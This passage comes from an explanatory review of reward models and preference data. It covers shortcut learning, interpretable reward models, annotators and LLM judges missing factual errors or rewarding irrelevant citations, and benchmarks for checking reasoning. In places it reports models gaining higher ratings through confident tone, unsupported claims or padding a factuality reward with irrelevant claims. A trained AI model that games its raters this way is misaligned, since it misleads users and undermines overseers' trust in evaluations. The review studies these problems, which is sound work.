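These experiments reveal shortcuts in finished reward models but not how training produced them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, arranged so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. They then measured how much the reward model's performance on a pair depended on having trained on it:

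counterfactual memorization = average probability of the annotator's choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it wasn't

If reward models trained on a pair give the annotator's choice a probability of 90%, and those trained without it give 35%, the pair's memorization is 0.55. A value near zero means that training on the pair made little difference, either because the models could already predict the choice from other pairs or because they did not learn it even when the pair was included.

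To find out which pairs needed memorizing, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and whether it complied with the request. They added information from the datasets, such as who wrote each response, and trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from the differences between the two responses in each pair. The network explained 38% to 63% of the variation in performance, depending on the dataset and whether the pairs were used in training.

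The reward models' performance on training pairs rose steeply with how much better users thought the chosen response was, but their performance on unseen pairs hardly rose except at the extremes. They learned many easy pairs individually without finding a rule that covered similar ones. In PRISM, this pattern is partly by design because the training objective used the users' ratings, but it also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models never received such ratings directly.

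In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model wrote each response. The reward models broadly favoured the same language models as the users did, so this shortcut often gives the right answer. But when the user had preferred a response from a generally weaker model, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair. This shortcut wasn't available in Community Alignment, where all responses in a comparison come from the same model. Instead, memorization was high for a group of users with less formal education, nearly all of whom joined in a separate second round of recruitment.

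On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour responses that were longer, more complex or more compliant, and they had to memorize many of the exceptions. In PRISM, some of the most heavily memorized pairs were ones in which the user had chosen a very short response, occasionally a single word. The reward models hadn't learned to predict when a user would prefer such a short response.

The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter backbone, which may encode less knowledge and rely more on shortcuts than a larger one would. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version with a larger model from the same family and reached the same conclusions. The measurements for unseen pairs are noisy because each is based on only five training runs. The links to individual features are correlations.

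### Looking inside the score

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find differences between responses in a dataset, can also break down a reward model's internal states. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into the reward model itself. They trained the autoencoder on a Llama model's states halfway through its layers, removed the later layers, and computed the reward as

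reward = sum of (feature activation × feature weight)

The version using the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. A developer can therefore see how much each active feature contributes to the score, and can change its weight without affecting responses in which it is inactive. Zhang and colleagues changed feature weights to shift the scores of safety-related responses. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, since a version with about four billion parameters scored 73.8 on RewardBench 2, close to the 73.1 of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on similar data.

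The features are harder to interpret than the sum that combines them. GPT-4o read passages that activated one positively weighted feature and described the feature as calculations and programming. Such a feature might reward a response for showing its working, but the description doesn't specify whether the working has to be correct. To show that a feature tracks correctness, researchers would have to test it on pairs of responses that are identical except for an error in one of them.

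### How far developers can remove shortcuts

The simplest repair leaves the reward model's training alone and edits the internal summary of the response. To remove the effect of length, Fein and colleagues average the summaries of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the result to a direction p of length one. They then replace each summary h with

h − (p · h) p

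which removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. This greatly reduced the effects of length, of expressed uncertainty and of the order in which answers appear, without a significant loss on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for agreement with the user or for the style of particular models, which apparently don't correspond to a single direction.

Such an edit requires the developer to know which shortcut to remove. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead prepare corrections for a list of features, such as length and confidence, and choose among them for each new dataset according to how strongly the scores depend on each feature, which doesn't require preference labels. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two retraining methods. On user votes in which style conflicted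 with the preferred response, accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%, so the corrections removed most of the pull towards the wrong response but left the reward models hardly better than guessing.

Other methods intervene during training. DynaCF, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), makes small changes to the chosen response's formatting, tone or wordiness and measures how much the margin shifts. A large shift suggests that the reward model is relying on style for that pair, so DynaCF gives the pair less weight in the loss. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's overall RewardBench 2 score barely changed, from 67.9 to 68.0. Computing the weights only once, before training, gave worse results than ordinary training.

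*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes how to find shortcuts without listing them in advance. A language model proposes reasons for a reward model's choices, and the method then edits responses to test whether those reasons affect the score. Fifty pairs were enough to find six possible shortcuts in one reward model. Developers can then add each shortcut to rejected responses and retrain, so that the shortcut no longer predicts which response is preferred.

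Better data have so far helped more than these repairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used no special method against shortcuts, ranked 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard pairs correctly, compared with 49.3% for a predecessor of the same size. The backbone mattered too, as a one-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same 26 million pairs reached only 57.8%.

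## Factual accuracy

How well a preference label reflects a factual error depends on how hard the error is to find. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) planted several errors in an answer about American independence. In one version, the thirteen colonies escape Spanish instead of British rule, which most readers would notice. That version also moves Congress's vote for independence from July 2 to August 2, which most would have to look up. If the wrong date were the only mistake in an answer with thirty claims, a reader would also have to decide which claims to look up.

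### How much a factual error lowers a rating

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much annotators care about such errors. They collected 900 responses to requests to summarize a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each response for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, so that filling in the error checklist could not influence the ratings.

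The researchers then used lasso regression, which predicts the overall rating from the error marks and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each weight estimates how far the rating falls when a response contains that error. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had zero weight, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of responses, so there is almost no evidence of how annotators would treat them.

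Factual errors may have had a small regression weight because raters noticed them but cared little, or because raters didn't notice them. Unreliable error marks may also explain some of the small weight. When several crowdworkers marked the same responses, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. False claims take more effort to find than refusals. Random mistakes in a predictor shrink its regression weight, so factual errors might have had a larger weight if the marks had been more accurate.

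The error marks were also systematically biased. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators were paying attention, since they rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently made them more likely to report factual errors. Asking annotators directly about accuracy therefore doesn't fully separate it from other qualities.

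In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of 1,500 new responses. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously and uncertainly, for example, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions made the language simpler or more complex. Separate groups again rated quality and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each response was. Because tone can also affect how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers themselves checked 300 responses for each kind of error to estimate the true rates.

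Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious responses contained fewer errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. This comparison excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% of responses to 24% under the cautious instruction. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

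Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. An assertive tone probably explains part of the first correlation by raising ratings, because responses written under an instruction to be assertive were rated slightly higher than ordinary ones. Better responses may also sound more confident.

In the earlier model of labelling, a confident tone therefore makes the flawed response more attractive (a higher s) and the flaw harder to notice (a lower d). If s rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while d falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the share of correct labels drops from 58% to 36%.

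### Citations in place of checking

When readers would have to look up a claim to check it, a citation can reassure them even if they never open the source. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search Arena*, using a public website where users compare responses from two anonymous models that search the web. They collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks and added response features, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry model.

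For about 800 conversations, they also checked whether the citations supported the text. A pipeline of language models split each response into claims, read the cited web pages and labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. *SciArena* reports a similar analysis of researchers' votes, but combines irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. A positive coefficient means that users preferred responses with more of the feature.

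| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much as supporting ones. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of supporting citations on the study's normalized scale raises the chance of winning to 57.2%, compared with 56.7% for irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, which is consistent with few users opening the sources, though there may also have been too few such citations to measure an effect.

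A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true. Some of the cited pages were on a related subject, and some claims went slightly beyond what their source supported. So some of the claims that users rewarded may have been true but poorly cited, and we can't tell from the coefficients how often users rewarded false ones.

Another experiment on the site suggests that votes do carry some information about facts. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat setting, and turned off inline citations so they couldn't sway the vote. Overall, users had no clear preference, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But on factual questions, they significantly preferred the version with search. Its answers tended to contain more precise dates, names and statistics, so users may have been rewarding accuracy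 or just the appearance of precision.

### Researchers who could open the sources

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) examines how researchers respond to citations, using 12,249 votes from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a dataset of scientific questions with 31 PhD-level annotators. Annotators in both datasets could access the cited sources.

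Their analysis separates the number of citations from their variety. They measure variety by entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a response's citations that go to source i. A response that cites four sources once each scores 2, and one that cites a single source four times scores 0. The next table gives the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its advantage on a feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same.

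| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The researchers thus preferred more varied citations but fewer of them, probably in part because they disliked repetition. A response scores 2 for variety whether it cites four sources once each or twice each, so going from four citations to eight at the same variety can mean citing the same papers again. The original SciArena analysis didn't hold variety fixed, which may be why it found a slightly positive effect for the number of citations.

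The penalty for mismatched citations is limited evidence of fact-checking. A mismatch means that a numbered citation has no entry in the reference list, or that an entry is never cited, and an annotator can see that without opening a source. The result also comes from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models. The negative coefficient for irrelevant or contradicting citations in SciArena is better evidence that the researchers considered whether sources supported the text.

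Several differences between the two platforms could explain the contrast. SciArena's initial voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training, while anyone could vote in Search Arena. SciArena also gave both models the same retrieved papers and removed most formatting. In Search Arena, models ran their own searches, so a response with more citations, even irrelevant ones, may also have contained more information. Access to sources probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, since Search Arena's users could also have opened the cited web pages.

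The contrast shows that people don't reward unsupported citations in every setting, but it can't show whether expertise, training, question type or platform design caused the difference. To find out, researchers could randomly assign the same pairs to annotators with and without training, or with and without access to the sources. Even then, a supporting citation would show only that a source agrees with the claim, and the source may be wrong.

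LLM judges responded to citations differently. Hou and colleagues tested four that had no access to the sources. All four preferred varied citations in SciArena, more strongly than the researchers did, but none significantly penalized mismatches in ResearchQA. When the team shuffled the words in titles or changed the years in the reference lists, the judges' preference for a response fell by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong paper, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges apparently relied more on whether a reference looked right than on whether it led to the right source.

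### One false claim in a long answer

An annotator who is willing to look up claims has limited time to do so. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), biographies written by a small Llama model contained about 28 checkable claims on average. Suppose an annotator compares one such biography, which has a single false claim, with another that has none, and looks up k of the first biography's 28 claims at random. The chance of finding the false claim, which replaces d in the labelling model, is then k/28. For the label to be more likely right than wrong, the annotator must check at least 5 claims if s is 0.6, 9 if s is 0.7 and 11 if s is 0.8.

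Web searches supported only 12 of the 28 claims in an average biography, so both responses in a real pair would probably contain errors. An annotator would have to estimate which had more errors or worse ones.

A reward model's ability to detect an error can depend on where the error is in the answer. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They inserted a false statement into one copy of an answer and a similar true statement at the same place in another copy.

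GPT-4o compared the two copies as an LLM judge and did well on short answers but worse on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. A Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was less affected by length but detected errors mainly near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because training pairs tend to differ in their later parts, since the prompt comes first and is the same for both responses. The model also computes its score from its internal state at the end of the text, which may give recent sentences more influence. The test covered only these two models, both from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

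If a reward model is less sensitive to false claims near the beginning of an answer than near the end, training against it will do less to discourage the early ones. A benchmark of short answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What planted errors show about judges

Pairs with planted errors can also show which kinds of factual error a judge misses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on 2,092 pairs of short explanations. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one explanation from a known correct answer and another with a planted flaw. The flaws included invented facts, exaggerated claims and missing qualifications.

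Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most measures. To find differences between them, Li and colleagues looked at the 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong. On these pairs, the best and worst judges differed by almost 80 percentage points in accuracy at detecting invented facts. Selecting pairs by the judges' mistakes exaggerates how badly they do in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the hard pairs, 89.7%, but got only 59.2% of the omissions right. Judges that were better at detecting invented facts tended to be worse at detecting omissions (rank correlation −0.86). On another 139 hard pairs, chosen without reference to the judges' mistakes, the two judges best at detecting omissions were among the bottom three overall.

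An answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. For example, advice about a painkiller may be accurate but fail to mention that people with a certain condition should avoid the drug. A judge that looks only for false statements will miss the omission.

Each pair in that test has one right response and one flawed one, so the pairs don't show whether a judge's scores fall as an answer gets worse. To test this, Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google and made five versions of each reference answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many errors. Six open-weight LLM judges scored all the versions with access to the reference answer. The researchers also tried a method that splits the answer and the reference into separate claims and compares the two sets.

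The measure of success was Kendall's tau, which is −1 if scores always fall as errors are added. The judges scored between −0.70 and −0.86, and three versions of the claim-by-claim method scored between −0.94 and −0.96. Without tied scores, −0.70 would mean ordering 85% of pairs of versions correctly, and −0.96 would mean 98%. Both approaches used the reference, so the advantage came from how they compared the answer with it.

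Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be defensible, though. The question in the independence example is whom the United States won its independence from. The first three flawed versions get dates and other details wrong but still contain the right answer, Britain. Only the last changes it to Spain. A judge that gives the first three similar scores may be rating how well they answer the question rather than how many errors they contain.

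Planted errors may also be easier to detect than ordinary ones. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality part of RewardBench 2, they found that reward models were less accurate on wrong responses from models answering normally than on wrong responses from models told to make subtle errors. This may be because language models, including the one a reward model is built on, share many of their natural mistakes. High accuracy on planted errors therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will catch the errors a policy makes during training.

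### What training on preferences does to accuracy

Preference training can make a model's answers less accurate even while people like them more. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, an evaluator gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a much larger share than before. Unverified claims also became more common, rising by about 4% on a test of political neutrality. An unverified claim may be true, but the model got higher ratings without having to support what it wrote.

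Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) measured factual errors more directly in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They trained seven models with DPO on preference data based on the Skywork dataset, whose labels come from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini then graded the models' responses for factual reliability from 0 to 10, and responses that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations. The last column shows a modified version of DPO that uses extra labels for factuality.

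| Model | Hallucinations before | After standard DPO | After DPO with factuality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. The two that improved had by far the highest rates at the start. This may be because the preferred responses were more accurate than what these two models usually wrote, but no more accurate than what the others wrote. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to labels that reward fluency and confidence, but they didn't test this separately.

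Their modified method first has GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It also demands a larger margin when only one response is factual, with the loss

−log σ(β × (m − λ))

where m measures how much training has shifted the model towards the chosen response, β is DPO's usual scaling constant and λ is the extra margin. For other pairs, λ is zero and the loss is the same as in standard DPO.

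This lowered the hallucination rate below its starting value in six of the seven models. The improvement came from information that the original preference labels lacked, so it doesn't show that models can learn accuracy from ordinary preference labels. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the grades, so the models may partly have learned to say what GPT-4o-mini labels as true. TruthfulQA, a separate test about common misconceptions, has fixed answers, and Qwen2.5-14B's score on one of its multiple-choice measures rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

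Amatya and colleagues got less encouraging results in October 2026, when they reproduced five other methods for making models more factual. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each and found no substantial improvement on a common set of tests. They used smaller training budgets than the original studies, so the methods might do better with more training. The results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how easily one number can mislead. These are the starting model and three of the five methods:

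| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% |

FactGRPO got the most questions right, mainly because it attempted far more of them. It answered 53% of all questions wrong, up from about 15%. FLAME, which uses DPO on pairs ranked partly by factual precision, was right more often when it answered, but only because it declined more questions.

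Even a reward that checks facts can favour something else. The main term in FactGRPO's reward is

supported claims / (1 + total claims)

A biography with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets a reward of 8/11, or 0.73. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises this to 13/16, or 0.81. About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained such claims, but the rate was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long answers, so there is no sign that this reward made the problem worse.

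Measurements of accuracy in long answers are uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand to test their automatic fact-checker. Among the claims on which the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably made the models look less accurate than they were. When the team checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed.

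## Logical validity in mathematics, code and argument

A reader can check a date by looking it up, but to check a step in an argument, they have to work out whether it follows from the lines before it. A wrong final answer shows that something failed along the way, but an argument with an invalid step can still reach the right answer.

### A right answer from an invalid step

Suppose a user asks for the smallest value of 1/x + 1/y when x and y are positive and add up to 1. A response might run as follows:

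1. For positive a and b, a + b ≥ 2√(ab), with equality when a = b.
2. So 1/x + 1/y ≥ 2/√(xy), with equality when x = y.
3. Since x + y = 1, equality occurs at x = y = 1/2.
4. The minimum is therefore 2 + 2 = 4.

The answer is right and lines 1 to 3 are true, but line 4 doesn't follow from them. The right-hand side of line 2 changes as x and y change, so the point where the two sides are equal needn't be the lowest point. It is the lowest point here only because the problem is symmetrical. If the user had asked about 1/x + 4/y, the same steps would have given 10, at x = 1/5, but the true minimum is 9, at x = 1/3. One more line repairs the original derivation. If x + y = 1, then xy is at most 1/4, so 2/√(xy) is never less than 4.

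The flawed response and the repaired one give the same answer in the same layout, and their lengths differ by one line. An annotator in a hurry might well prefer the shorter one. A program that compares only final answers would accept both.

Code has the same problem, since a program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input. An ordinary argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion but invalid reasoning, as in "South Africa's president lives in South Africa; Ramaphosa lives in South Africa; so Ramaphosa is South Africa's president." The same reasoning would imply that every other resident of South Africa is its president.

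Numbered lines and a clearly marked answer make even invalid reasoning look orderly, and a dataset can accidentally reward that appearance. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in the original RewardBench, the preferred answers to mathematics problems often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could rank such pairs correctly from the formatting alone.

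### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Three benchmarks from October 2024 were designed to make such shortcuts less useful. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each mathematics or coding problem several times, then kept one correct and one incorrect response. They checked the mathematics responses against known answers and the code with unit tests. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the responses so that each existed in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

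Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per problem. In the three easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the three normal ones the styles match, and in the three hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. The top reward model in 2024 averaged 70.1% across all domains and difficulty levels, but on hard pairs it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

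One explanation is that reward models can recognise correct work but give style too much weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests this. The researchers trained a reward model with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone on Skywork preference data. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change the model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then chose weights intended to improve performance on the hard comparisons at the expense of the easy ones, reversed the labels of the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, and retrained the model.

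| Accuracy on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Mathematics, after | 77.3% | 58.4% | 35.2% |
| Code, before | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Code, after | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |

In mathematics, the new weights raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it by a similar amount on easy ones, and accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. The weights apparently made the model less sensitive to style without making it better at recognising correct solutions. In code they had almost no effect, although they raised accuracy on hard chat pairs by 36 points. Even with matched styles, the model was barely better than chance at telling working programs from broken ones, so too much weight on style was only part of the problem, at least for code.

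*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) controls style in another way, by pairing responses from the same model, which tend to look alike. The researchers sampled several GPT-4o responses to each of a set of difficult questions with known answers, and kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly. The 350 pairs cover college-level knowledge, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming.

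The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested were right on 59% to 64% of pairs. On the 42 programming pairs, four of the five scored exactly 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model used as an LLM judge, scored 80.9% overall and got every programming pair right. These scores understate its lead, because an LLM judge had to pick the correct response consistently when the order of the two responses was swapped. An LLM judge that guessed independently each time would score about 25%, compared with 50% for a reward model that guessed.

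Tan and colleagues also asked four of the judges to solve the problems themselves. Most were about as good at solving as at judging overall, but this varied by subject. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems and judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. Claude's overall accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when it had written the responses itself. Some of that drop occurred because those pairs were harder in general, but a judge is also likely to miss mistakes that it would make itself.

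The third benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, is closer to how developers use reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. The prompts came from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following, all with automatic checks. The best reward model picked the correct response in 69% of pairs.

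Response length could still mislead on this benchmark. On the programming problems, a baseline that always favoured the longer response was right only 31% of the time. Always choosing the shorter program would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, more often than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges tested. When reward models chose the best of up to 32 programs, many made worse choices as the number of candidates grew.

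Scores on all three benchmarks have risen since. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives the recent figures for RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the one for Preference Proxy Evaluations.

| Benchmark | Best reward model in 2024 | Best reward model in 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, average | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 69% | 75.1% |

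The 92.8% and 80.0% belong to the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which also scored 77.6 on mathematics in RewardBench 2. The comparison by Wang and colleagues doesn't include that version. The 75.1% is for a version built on Qwen3, which scores lower on the other two benchmarks, so the best score is probably above 75.1%. LLM judges have reached similar levels. In *Skill-RM*, Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.8% on RM-Bench and 80.8% on JudgeBench with an ordinary prompt, and a larger Qwen model that followed a written evaluation procedure scored 85.2% on JudgeBench.

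These results show that a reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can learn to recognise many correct solutions, but not that it can do so from unaided human choices. Language models labelled most of the pairs, and the annotators working for Liu and colleagues had tools.

All three benchmarks also label mathematics solutions as correct or incorrect mainly by their final answers. They would label the flawed derivation above as correct, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a reward model can detect an invalid step.

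### What a scorer checks

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models rely on when they score mathematics solutions. The researchers deleted the question, changed its numbers, swapped it for another question, or cut some of the solution's steps, and measured how much the score changed.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores little. The deletion that changed them most was removing all the working and leaving only the final answer. Changing the numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on grade-school problems.

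Xu and colleagues then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for two pairings of a language model with a scorer. The stronger model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen specialised in mathematics, and the weaker is a general 1-billion-parameter Llama.

| What the scorer received | Stronger model, best of 16 | Weaker model, best of 8 |
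|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

From results like these, Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The stronger model's results fit that conclusion, since deleting the question reduced the gain from selection by only 0.4 points. But that gain was only 2.1 points, so there was little to lose. For the weaker model, deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained. Having the question helps more when many of the candidates are wrong.

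A good scorer would also show some of this behaviour. If the numbers in a question change and the solution stays the same, the solution becomes wrong and its score should fall. Most solutions repeat the numbers they were given, so a scorer can check much of the working without the question. The experiment shows that the scorers rely mostly on the solution, but it can't show whether they follow the logic or recognise what a good solution typically looks like. The flawed derivation is internally consistent, matches the question and resembles a standard textbook proof, so a scorer of either kind might accept it.

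These scorers learned from correctness labels and not from human preferences. Each training solution had a label z, which was 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and training minimized

−[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)]

where r is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The results therefore don't directly measure what a reward model trained on preferences does.

These results suggest that labels about correctness may not be enough to make reward models check reasoning. The models had such labels and could still rank solutions almost as well without the question as with it. Preference labels reflect correctness only when the annotator notices the error, so they are less likely to teach a reward model to check each step.

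Preference training may make a model good at detecting when a solution answers the wrong question, without making it any better at detecting that line 4 doesn't follow from line 3. Some preference datasets include rejected responses that answer a slightly different question, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*, and a reward model has to use the prompt to rank those pairs. The leading reward model on RewardBench 2 almost always picked the on-topic response.

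### Labels for steps and labels for outcomes

A more direct approach is to label each step. An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, usually based on the final answer, while a process reward model learns from step labels and estimates the probability that the solution is correct so far. The flawed derivation counts as a success under outcome labels, but line 4 counts as an error under step labels if the labeler notices it.

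Step labels are expensive, so developers often generate them automatically. A language model continues the solution many times from a step, and the step is labeled good if the continuations often reach the right answer. This works well for arithmetic slips, which usually lead to a wrong answer. But nearly every continuation from line 4 would reach the correct answer, 4, so the method would label the invalid step as good.

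The Llama experiments by Xu and colleagues included an outcome scorer and a process scorer with the same backbone. Choosing the best of eight solutions gave 35.2% accuracy with the outcome scorer and 33.0% with the process scorer. This comparison covers only one pair of scorers and one small language model. Accuracy also counts only final answers, so it can't show whether the process scorer preferred solutions with sounder steps.

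PRMBench tests whether process reward models can find particular kinds of flaw in individual steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model. Out of 100, it scored 67.4 on steps that contradict one another, 57.7 on steps with a missing condition and 55.0 on circular reasoning. It scored 99.7 on correct solutions that reach the answer by different routes. The model rarely rejected correct solutions, but it often accepted steps that assumed what they were supposed to prove or left out a condition they needed.

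Further training on 12,000 paired examples, in three rounds, raised the score for circular reasoning to 63.2 and the score for missing conditions to 61.9. The overall score rose only from 65.5 to 67.3 because some other scores fell. The later rounds made a second model accept bad steps much less often and reject good ones slightly more often.

### Grading the working

Schoolteachers do a similar task when they mark exams, giving credit for the working as well as the answer. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten solutions by high-school students to 14 problems on topics such as derivatives and conic sections. They converted the handwriting to text and had experts mark each solution step by step. Four LLM judges then graded the same solutions using a reference solution and the marking scheme.

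A second person independently re-marked 50 randomly chosen solutions to see how much of any disagreement came from the marking scheme itself. The two human marks were identical for 82% of these solutions and never differed by two points or more. The judges' figures below cover all 224 student solutions and 224 language-model solutions to the same problems.

| Judge | Same mark as the expert, student solutions | Off by two points or more, student solutions | Same mark as the expert, model-written solutions |
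|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

The human comparison covers a smaller sample, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference of more than 40 points.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini's mark was off by at least two points. In 41% of them, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 31%, Gemini was too lenient about logical gaps, such as a missing condition. The flawed derivation has such a gap. The remaining 28% involved skipped steps or unusual notation.

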